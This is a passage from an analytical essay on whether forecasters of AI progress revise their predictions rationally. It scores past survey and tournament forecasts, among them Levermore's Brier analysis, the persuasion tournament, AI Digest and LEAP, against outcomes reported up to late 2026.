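Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance falls to zero and stays there, so the movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the movement is 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

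Cotra first gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, then raised it to 35% two years later. If a forecaster's updates are consistent, the squared changes in a 15% forecast should add up to an average of 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275, by the time the question resolves. Her 20-point rise contributed 0.2², or 0.04, which is just under a third of that total. On its face, this is a moderate amount of movement for two years.

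But her uncertainty rose from 0.1275 to 0.2275, because 35% is closer to an even chance. If she was rational in 2020, the two years must also have been able to go in ways that would have made her more certain. Suppose she had seen a one in four chance of moving to 35% and a three in four chance of falling to about 8%. Those possibilities average 15%, and they give an expected movement and an expected fall in uncertainty of 0.013 each. The rise to 35% would then be the less likely outcome of a sensible forecast.

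A rational forecaster who starts at 15% has up to a 43% chance (15/35) of reaching 35% at some point. Any higher chance would raise the average of their possible later forecasts above 15%. Cotra's revision from 15% to 35% is therefore unsurprising and is not evidence of a mistake.

Only a large amount of movement can show that a forecaster moves too much. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a rational person starting at 15% has less than a 5% chance of a lifetime movement above about 1.95. Cotra would need 49 changes as large as hers to reach that level, and her successors' more frequent revisions also fall well short of it. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* recorded a rise from about 15% to just under 30% in its author's probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which adds about 0.02 of movement. The author called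 these guesses unstable. Three round trips between 15% and 30% would match the expected lifetime total without anyone learning whether the event will happen, but it would take more than 40 round trips to cross the 5% threshold.

One forecast is not enough to prove that a forecaster revised too little. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, with the same small chance of a gaffe every day. If he never makes one, an observer's probability that he wins rises slightly each day, and the total movement is small. A gaffe would have required one large revision.

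AI forecasts can behave the same way. Suppose someone gives a 15% chance of TAI by 2036, spread evenly at about 1% a year from 2020. In the 85% of cases where TAI doesn't arrive, the probability falls by about one point a year to zero. The total movement is then roughly 0.0014, a hundredth of the expected amount, even though the forecaster updated correctly. The expected amount is much larger because it includes the 15% of cases where TAI arrives and the probability jumps to 100%.

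Many forecasts together can reveal more than a single forecast. For 200 independent questions that all start at 50%, a rational forecaster's total movement averages 50 and has at least a 95% chance of falling between 14.6 and 85.4. For 20 such questions, the method gives no lower limit. Nobody has 200 independent forecasts about the arrival of human-level AI, because whatever changes the probability for 2036 also changes it for 2035 and 2040.

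Median years are harder still to judge. Augenblick and Rabin prove that we can't put a limit on how often a rational person's average estimate of a quantity will swing back and forth without knowing how uncertain the person was. The same difficulty applies to medians. If the probability curve is nearly flat, a little news can move the median by decades, as seems to have happened with FAOL. The 13-year shift in 2023 corresponds to a rise of about 17 percentage points in the probability of HLMI by 2047, from a third to a half. That is close to Cotra's 20 points for 2036, so the two revisions were more alike than the dates suggest.

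### Confidence or inattention

If the researchers had good grounds for forecasting 2060, they had no reason to change the date until something unexpected happened. Their answers about particular tasks give this reading some support. Grace and colleagues found that researchers had since moved their forecasts to later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey and to earlier dates for the other three. Forecasts naturally slip somewhat as time passes without a result. Still, people who expected slower progress on most tasks and faster progress on a few could reasonably have left their HLMI forecast unchanged.

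There is also evidence that the surveyed researchers updated their forecasts for a specific task when AI improved at it. In 2016 researchers gave an even chance that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In 2019, after the first large language models, *Forecasting AI Progress* found that researchers gave the same odds for 2034. They had noticed that computers were getting better with text, but they did not apply this to their HLMI forecasts. Perhaps they thought language was a small part of the problem. Someone who believed that robotics was the main obstacle could accept the 25-year change for novels and still keep 2060 for HLMI.

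This is hard to believe as the whole explanation. In 2023, the researchers' forecast moved to 2047, from 2060 fourteen months earlier. A well-founded forecast should not change that much so quickly unless those months were exceptional. GPT-4 was a large advance, but Wiblin points out that an Epoch AI index combining about 40 benchmarks rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, and sped up only with the reasoning models of late 2024. The researchers made their biggest revision in a year of ordinary progress by that measure, which suggests they were catching up with evidence that had been building for some time.

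The surveyed researchers moved their forecasts earlier for specific tasks as well as for HLMI. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the median dates moved an average of one year earlier, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Since more than a year had also passed between rounds, a task that had been eight years away would now be about six years away. That reduction of around a quarter is not far short of the one-third reduction for HLMI. Because the change was so broad, it looks more like a reassessment of the field than a panicked reaction to one well-known chatbot.

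Inattention is probably the better explanation for why the surveyed researchers' average forecast stayed at 2060 from 2016 to 2022. They had spent 15 minutes on a survey, and most had no reason to keep a forecast up to date. A large sample also makes vague opinions look firm, because individual errors cancel, so the average could have stayed the same even if few respondents had thought hard about the date.

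Analysts who make forecasts for a living are tempted to revise them too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined over 3,000 forecasters who assigned probabilities to nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved on average 20% more than was rational. On a large sports betting market, movement was about right once brief price fluctuations were excluded. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so some of the difference between two AI forecasters may be due to temperament.

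The two groups may also differ because they respond to different kinds of evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people made too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, both in a tightly controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. An analyst who revises every quarter mostly deals with weak evidence, such as one model's score or a disappointing launch. OpenAI's GPT-5 was on the existing trend, according to Wiblin, but the public treated it as a flop, and forecasts swung towards later dates in 2025 while the Epoch AI index was rising faster than before. Researchers surveyed every few years have a large body of accumulated evidence to consider, and people tend to underreact to evidence that strong. Nobody has tested AI forecasters for this pattern, but it would make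 analysts' forecasts move too much and survey forecasts too little even if both groups had the same ability.

Keeping a forecast steady is more impressive when the date is close, because it is a riskier commitment. A researcher who kept forecasting 2060 from 2016 to 2022 had little to explain away, since almost any rate of progress was compatible with that date. Kokotajlo arrived at a date of 2030 in 2021, and five years later his project's dates for AGI were around 2028. Over those years his wait shrank from nine years to about two, so AI had to advance roughly on his schedule for him to keep the date. He did move his forecast later for a time in 2025, so it was less steady than the end points suggest.

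### Repeated shifts in one direction

A rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects to raise her probability next year, she should raise it today. Most shifts since 2020 have been towards earlier dates, and repeated shifts in that direction look like a failure to learn.

The evidence for any one person is thin. Kokotajlo's published medians, for a succession of milestones, went from 2034 to 2030, 2027, 2028, late 2029, mid-2028 and late 2027, and his project's dates moved earlier again in November 2026. Five of these moves were earlier and two were later. Seven tosses of a fair coin give at least five heads or at least five tails 45% of the time. This comparison slightly understates how unusual the record is, because a median should drift later when nothing arrives, but his forecasts did move in both directions.

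Adding other forecasters provides less evidence than their number suggests. Cotra, the LessWrong forecasters and the surveyed researchers all moved their forecasts earlier between 2020 and 2023, but they were watching the same language models, so their revisions are closer to one observation than to hundreds of independent ones.

Forecasts can rationally shift in the same direction several times in a row. In 2020 there was a real possibility that deep learning would stop improving, and a clear stall would have made most forecasts much later. Each year without a stall therefore justified moving forecasts slightly earlier. Cotra, who had thought a stall unlikely, made only a small adjustment for this in 2022. Someone who had thought a stall more likely should have made a larger one.

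This explanation works for small revisions but not for one of 10 or 13 years, which needs evidence that the forecaster had thought unlikely. Much of Cotra's revision came from a different idea of what TAI would require, and she could have had that idea in 2020. She published her forecasts for 2026 in January, and a month later she wrote that she had underestimated AI again. A forecaster who has twice found that she underestimated AI has a reason to move her dates earlier before more news arrives. Cotra also had a reason for caution, because her forecasts for 2025 had been too high on almost every benchmark and far too low on revenue.

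## Researchers' predictions of specific tasks, checked against events

Researchers in the surveys that produced the HLMI dates also predicted when AI would manage particular tasks, such as folding laundry or proving a theorem. The 2016 survey covered 32 tasks and the 2023 survey covered 39. AI has since done many of these tasks, and the predicted dates for some others have passed, so many of the predictions can already be checked against events.

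### From a median date to a score

In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of translating text as well as a fluent but untrained bilingual person by 2024. Either outcome is consistent with an even chance, so such a date can only be tested together with others. If 20 median dates have passed and AI has done only three of the tasks, the dates were too early.

That test ignores tasks whose median dates are still in the future. A fuller test picks one day and reads from each curve the probability that the task would be possible by then, so forecasts of 10% count as well as forecasts of 50%. But this makes a near miss look like a bad error. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives the example of an event that a forecaster thought likely by 7 July and that happened on 14 July. Scoring the same curve on many different days largely removes the problem, because the forecaster then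 scores badly for that one week and well for all the later ones.

The surveyed researchers estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Outsiders can see only what labs have built and published, and labs may never have tried some feasible tasks, so a count of public achievements will tend to underestimate how many tasks are feasible.

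### The 2016 forecasts in February 2023

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey's predictions for all 32 tasks, using the answers of respondents who had named years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Because the definition of "feasible" allowed a year for implementation, he took the predicted probability that each task would be feasible within 5.5 years and checked whether AI had publicly done it by about 6.5 years after the survey.

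He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The forecasts implied about nine. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander is just as favourable, and credits only the survey's respondents with foreseeing the AI revolution.

The Brier score also depends on which tasks AI did. Researchers had given a 90% chance that AI could win the World Series of Poker within 5.5 years, and Levermore judged that it could, so the squared error is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. They had given laundry folding a 50% chance, and AI did not achieve it, so the error is 0.25. They had given a little over a 10% chance that AI could transcribe speech as well as a person, and it did. Levermore rounded such probabilities down to the last figure the researchers had given, in this case 10%, so the error is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81.

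His table of forecasts and verdicts is enough to rebuild the whole score:

| Probability at 5.5 years | Tasks | Done | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50%, counted as 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% to 89%, counted as 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and lower is better.

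Levermore also tested whether earlier or later dates would have done better, by stretching or shrinking every wait. Both changes made the score worse, and he took this as modest support for the researchers' other forecasts. Much of the contrast comes from rounding, however. Many respondents had answered "five years" for a 10% or 50% chance, so even a small shift pushes a batch of tasks across the 5.5-year line together. Drawing straight lines between the three points, instead of rounding, gives a flatter result:

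| Forecast | Levermore's score | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| As given | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Every wait cut by a factor of 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The differences in the last column are too small to say much about whether the researchers' dates were too early or too late.

Another simple baseline is a forecaster who correctly expected about nine successes but, not knowing which tasks they would be, gave every task a 28% chance. That forecaster would have scored 0.22, the same as the researchers. The researchers were right about the amount of progress, but their knowledge of individual tasks added almost nothing to their score.

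Levermore reached a more favorable conclusion on this point by randomly shuffling the forecasts among the tasks, which raised the score to 0.31. He did this only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The researchers did rank the tasks with some accuracy. AI had done none of the four tasks to which they gave less than 10%, six of the 20 between 10% and 49%, and four of the eight at 50% or more. But misplaced confidence, especially about games, offset this advantage. They had expected AI to beat people at new levels of Angry Birds within four years, and it had not.

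A score based on 32 verdicts is also sensitive to each one. Levermore first judged that AI could not yet explain its moves in games to a layman, then changed his mind, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

### Ten tasks in late 2026

Almost four years have passed since that scoring, and the later surveys added harder tasks. The ten tasks below include some that AI did earlier than forecast, some that it did later and some that remain undecided. The 2016 survey dates come from the combined forecasts in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which sometimes differ from the figures Levermore used.

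| Task | Survey | Median date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2016 | 2019 | Late: not done by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | Early 2022 | Late: not done by February 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | Done, roughly on time |
| Produce a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2016 | Late 2027 | Undecided |
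| Build a website that takes payments | 2023 | By 2028 | Done, about two years early |
| Fine-tune an open language model | 2023 | By 2028 | Done, about two years early |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2016 | 2034 | Probably not done |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the bestseller list | 2016 | 2049 | Undecided |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2016 | 2059 | Largely done, over 30 years early |
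| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2024 | 2054 | Done in September 2026, about 28 years early |

The translation task only requires AI to translate as well as a person who speaks both languages but has no training as a translator. Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI fell short. Language models now reach that level for most kinds of text in the major languages, and probably did so by about 2024.

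The payment site is a harder test. The AI has to build the pages, the server software and a secure link to a payment service from a specification, with no further help. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 researchers gave AI at least an even chance of doing this by 2028. The researchers gave the same odds for fine-tuning, which means downloading an open language model and training it further until its score on a chosen benchmark rises. According to Todd, by April 2026 the best models could succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person three hours. A simple payment site takes a person about that long, and fine-tuning needs less code.

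Folding laundry and playing Angry Birds, by contrast, have taken longer than the median forecasts. Robots have folded laundry in demonstrations, but the survey also requires the speed of an ordinary employee in a clothes shop. Even if a robot has reached that speed since February 2023, it did so at least a year after the median date. For Angry Birds the delay is at least three and a half years, perhaps partly because the big labs lost interest in such games.

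Go is on the list because the task requires an AI to win with only as much practice as Lee Sedol, the champion AlphaGo beat in 2016. Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games, while AlphaGo had probably played about a hundred million against itself. A lab has little to gain from attempting this now, so the lack of a success is weak evidence that AI can't do it.

The song and novel predictions are hard to check because commercial success depends on who releases a work and how they promote it, as well as on its quality. AI can now produce a complete recording with vocals from a short description, but it is hard to tell whether such a song is good enough for the Top 40. Similarly, the lack of an AI novel on the bestseller list doesn't show that AI can't write one good enough, although the appearance of one would settle the question.

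The forecast for an AI-written bestselling novel is also the least stable. The first report on the 2016 survey gave 2049, but *Forecasting AI Progress* later calculated 2059 from the same answers. By 2023, researchers expected an AI bestseller within ten years. Among respondents who named years, the typical predicted wait fell by six years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The predicted waits for translation, a hit song and Go fell by one and a half to three years, which could be chance.

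### The mathematics prediction

The researchers' largest known error was about mathematics. The 2023 survey introduced a task in which AI receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems and must "solve one without more input from humans". It gave as an example the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey.

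In December 2024 the survey team asked researchers about the task again, and the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that follows the standard equations of fluid motion always stays smooth or can break down. In November 2026 AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that determines how the prime numbers are distributed. Both results came within two years of the survey, whose median forecast for one such result had been about 29 years away.

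The forecast would have been wrong even without these two proofs, because the task accepts any long-standing problem of similar stature. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. With so many, it makes little difference how strictly one applies the rule against human input to any single case.

On the simplest curve with a median of 2054, the chance of a solution within the first 21 months is about 4%. A 4% forecast of something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. Events with a 4% chance do happen, but when one does, it is reasonable to suspect the forecast before luck.

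The respondents had reasons to predict an earlier date. DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, and OpenAI had released o1 that September. But an Olympiad problem has a known solution that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours, and a researcher could reasonably have thought a prize problem was much harder. Experts on the LEAP panel were also cautious, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

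Earlier surveys contained the same error. In 2016, researchers predicted that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in 2050 and routinely prove publishable theorems in 2059. Among respondents who named years, the typical wait for HLMI fell sharply between 2022 and 2023, the year GPT-4 was released. Their typical wait for publishable theorems did not change, though the estimate could be off by seven years in either direction.

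Researchers seem to have assumed that the tasks hardest for people would also be hardest for machines. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestseller about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. They also expected it to fold laundry before it could find and patch a security flaw in widely used software. AI learned mathematics and programming faster than either ordering implied.

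The theorem task requires AI to routinely come up with theorems as well as prove them. The famous proofs of problems that mathematicians posed decades ago show that AI can prove theorems, but they are weaker evidence that it can come up with new ones that a top journal would publish.

### Ambiguous tasks and rival dates

Such conditions affect many verdicts. The high-school history essay, for example, had to earn high marks and also pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore counted it as not yet done in February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's release. A judge who cared mainly about the marks might have counted it as done, which would have worsened the Brier score because the researchers had given the essay less than a 50% chance.

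Respondents may read the tasks more strictly than the people who score them. Levermore counted winning at poker as done by February 2023, but Grace and colleagues kept every 2016 task in the later surveys, even those they thought AI had already managed, and respondents in October 2023 still put poker years away. The method always places a task in the future, because each fitted curve starts from zero in the year of the survey. Still, few respondents can have thought the task was finished, or the typical answer would have been close to zero years. Either they had not heard of the results or they had a harder task in mind. If respondents in 2016 also meant something harder, some of Levermore's ten successes should not count in the forecasts' favor.

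As with HLMI, the forecasts depend on whether respondents were asked to name years or give probabilities. People who named years in 2016 put 28 of the 32 tasks within ten years, while the combined forecasts, which include both groups, put only 20 there. For the Go task, the typical respondent who named a year said 8.5 years, which would make it due around the end of 2024 and now two years overdue. The combined forecast for Go is 2034, seven years away.

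The forecast for a hit song also depended on how the question was asked. The median respondent who was asked for a year gave AI a 50% chance of producing one within ten years, while the median respondent who was asked for the probability at ten years said 27.5%. If AI could produce such a song by mid-2026, the Brier score is 0.25 for the first group and 0.53 for the second. If it could not, the scores are 0.25 and 0.08. Levermore checked ten tasks for this effect and found that people who gave probabilities made later forecasts for five tasks and earlier forecasts for two, with no difference for the other three.

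### One breakthrough, several successes

Three of the ten tasks that Levermore counted as done involve answering questions: simple factual ones, open-ended ones, and ones with no agreed answer. A single good chatbot can do all three. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months later and none of the three had been done by February 2023, the count would have been seven. The Brier score would have improved to 0.16, because the researchers had thought two of the three unlikely.

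This dependence makes the agreement between the nine successes expected and the ten observed less impressive. If the forecasts were calibrated and the 32 outcomes were independent, there would usually be between five and 13 successes. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between every pair of tasks, anything from none to about 20 would be unsurprising. Ten successes are therefore consistent with good forecasts, but also with forecasts that were considerably too early or too late.

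The errors in mathematics also overlap, because the Putnam competition, publishable theorems and the prize problems all depend on the same ability. The three errors therefore amount to one large error.

### From tasks to the HLMI date

HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest one. That the researchers were 28 years out on mathematics therefore doesn't imply that HLMI will also arrive decades before 2047. Suppose a researcher in 2024 expected AI to solve a prize problem in mathematics in 2054, match surgeons in 2050 and wire a house in 2045, with everything else done sooner. Removing mathematics from her list would move her date for HLMI only from 2054 to 2050. The latest remaining tasks are physical, and the researchers' date for at least one physical task, laundry, was too early.

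The surveyed researchers' forecasts were not entirely consistent. Their combined forecast in 2023 had machines solving a prize problem after HLMI arrived, although a machine that can do every task could solve one. The researchers had not derived one forecast from the other, so no fixed rule converts an error on a task into an error on HLMI.

The length of the forecasts is a better reason to doubt the HLMI date. The researchers expected most of the 2016 tasks to take 3 to 18 years, and their overall record on those was respectable. Only three forecasts were longer than 20 years, and so closer to the 45-year forecast for HLMI. These were for the Putnam competition, publishable theorems and the bestseller. AI achieved the first two in roughly a quarter to a third of the predicted time. Levermore knew of no evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over decades,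 but these cases suggest that the researchers did not.

However, that evidence is biased toward tasks that AI achieved early, because a task forecast for 2050 can't be late yet. Even if equal numbers of long-range forecasts were too early and too late, the first ones to be settled would all be cases where AI arrived ahead of time. Two closely related tasks are also a small sample.

AI progress in mathematics could still affect the HLMI date indirectly. An AI that can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades may be able to do much of the research needed for better robots. The surveyed researchers expected the automation of AI research even later than HLMI. If they misjudged research in general as badly as they misjudged mathematics, their dates for surgery and house wiring are probably too late as well. But if mathematics is an exception because proofs can be checked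 without experiments, those dates could still be about right.

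## Different forecasters tested on the same questions

Scores on different questions are hard to compare because some questions are easier than others. Since 2021, several contests and panels have asked different kinds of people the same questions about AI at about the same time. Most compared experts with superforecasters, and none compared a team of safety analysts with a team of ML researchers.

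Jacob Steinhardt, an ML professor, ran one of the earliest contests in mid-2021. Professional superforecasters predicted that by June 2022 the best model would solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition math questions. Many considered a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model solved about half. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters' predictions were too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and ML experts underestimated progress by even more.

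Steinhardt made his own forecasts for 2023, and the results on two benchmarks were close to the middle of the range he expected. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the result on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, fell at the 66th. But he is one person, and he does both machine learning and safety research, so his accuracy doesn't show that either group forecasts better.

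### The 2022 persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for which it recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk (threats such as human extinction). Together they answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams and had incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

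By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI performance, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
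| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts thought Olympiad gold almost four times as likely as superforecasters did, though both groups thought it very unlikely.

The averages are less bad than they look, because even a calibrated forecaster would average 50%, not 100%. This assumes each figure is the probability of a result at least as good as the real one, since half of all results should fall in the lower half of the forecast. On four independent questions, a calibrated forecaster would average 24.6% or less about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less about once in a thousand. But better language models raised all four results, so the questions weren't independent and both averages are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than those odds imply, though the superforecasters, who averaged 9.7%, still did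 clearly worse.

The experts may have done better because they knew more about AI, or because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field. The results on the climate questions give some support to the second explanation. In both fields the experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

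Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen.

The tournament provides little information about safety analysts and ML researchers as separate groups. The organisers classed each expert as a specialist in AI, in another source of existential risk, or in existential risk generally. A safety analyst and a conference author could both count as AI experts, and the published results don't give the number of each.

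### One safety analyst against the superforecasters

Three of the tournament's questions closely matched inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures with the median answers of 31 or 32 superforecasters. Too few AI experts answered the questions for a separate analysis of their forecasts.

| Quantity | Cotra | Superforecasters | Evidence by 2023 |
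|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | About $50 million for GPT-4, trained in 2022 |
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | Already higher than both forecasts |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About nine months |

The superforecasters' forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was out of date almost immediately. OpenAI was training GPT-4 the same year at a cost that already exceeded it, although nobody outside the company could have known the amount. *Who’s right about inputs to the biological anchors model* judged Cotra a bit too aggressive on spending and the superforecasters much too conservative. Cotra had become less confident of a billion-dollar run by 2025, but the later spending data fit her model well.

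Cotra was also closer on operations per dollar, but much of that gap exists because she allowed for the discounts large companies get on chips, while the tournament asked about retail prices.

The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra did. Their question was easier because it covered only image classification, but Cotra's slower rate was the most damaging error in her model.

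Hadshar then put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model, which moved its median from 2050 to about 2090. The biggest reason was that the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years after 2024, while Cotra's figure was 2.5 years.

The superforecasters' own opinion was more sceptical still. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave a 3.75% chance that transformative AI, defined here as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, would arrive by 2070. But they gave only a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, though a later deadline can't make it less likely. The tournament's experts were even less consistent, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Forecasters who can handle questions about the next two years evidently don't have settled estimates for the second half of the century.

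### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's survey in the winter of 2024–25 asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less, so only about 60 people had more than five years. Epoch AI did not count how many were safety analysts or had published at ML conferences, though the respondents' views on risk were typical of the safety community.

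The last column below compares how far each score rose with how far the median respondent expected it to rise.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise as a share of forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended ML research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
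| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

These forecasts are good, with two nearly exact and errors in both directions. But respondents who answered later had an advantage, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. The starting scores in the table include o3, but about a third of the respondents answered before the announcement and had to predict that jump as well.

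The respondents did less well on questions about the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting point of $4.7 billion, which was several months old, and Epoch AI estimates that the up-to-date figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would give at most $19 billion even from the correct starting point. Revenue rose 4.8-fold, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

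They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Some results fell above the median forecast and others below it, so predicting generally higher or lower scores did little to improve accuracy.

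A few well-known safety analysts did very well. Cotra came third. Of the AI Futures Project staff, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo ranked eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3. The staff placings cover only those who agreed to be named, so weaker results may be missing. Their colleague Lifland decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he kept himself off the public leaderboard. The leaderboard is decent evidence that some safety analysts can forecast a year ahead, but it has no comparable group of ML researchers.

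### LEAP's forecasts, overtaken within months

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, has more people with technical backgrounds. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who took part in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. At most 120 of them, the computer scientists and the people from industry, resemble the ML researchers in the conference surveys. Safety analysts have no category of their own and could be in any of the four.

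Todd's forecasts as a panel member can be compared with the median expert's on three measures for the end of 2026:

| Measure | Median expert | Todd | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Below 32% | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 14% | 23% | At least 33% by about the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task a model completes 80% of the time, in hours of expert work | 3.4 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

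The FrontierMath forecasts were the least accurate. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025, above Todd's forecast for the end of 2026. He had expected 97% in 2030, and AI came within three points of that more than three years early. Only 23% of LEAP's experts had forecast that AI would essentially master the benchmark by the end of 2030.

The panel answered the programming question between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure a few weeks after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

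That benchmark is small, however. A reader pointed out that it contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. On that count, GPT-5.2 added only two to the number of problems AI had solved. Todd gives a higher figure for the end of 2025, 53%, or eight problems. The forecast was much too low on either figure, but the size of the error depends on a few problems.

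The third measure, from METR, is the most informative because it shows what the experts assumed. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. To reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it would have to double about every seven months, which is almost exactly METR's long-run rate. If it doubled every 135 days, as it has in recent years, it would reach 5.6 hours. The experts had apparently extended the long-run trend, whereas Todd's forecast of six hours fits the recent one. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

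The groups' forecasts differed very little on this question. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among members of the public. Everyone relied on much the same trend, so specialist knowledge had little chance to help.

### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

In October 2026, Todd compared how well several kinds of forecaster had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He judged that he had done better than most forecasters but had also expected slower progress than occurred.

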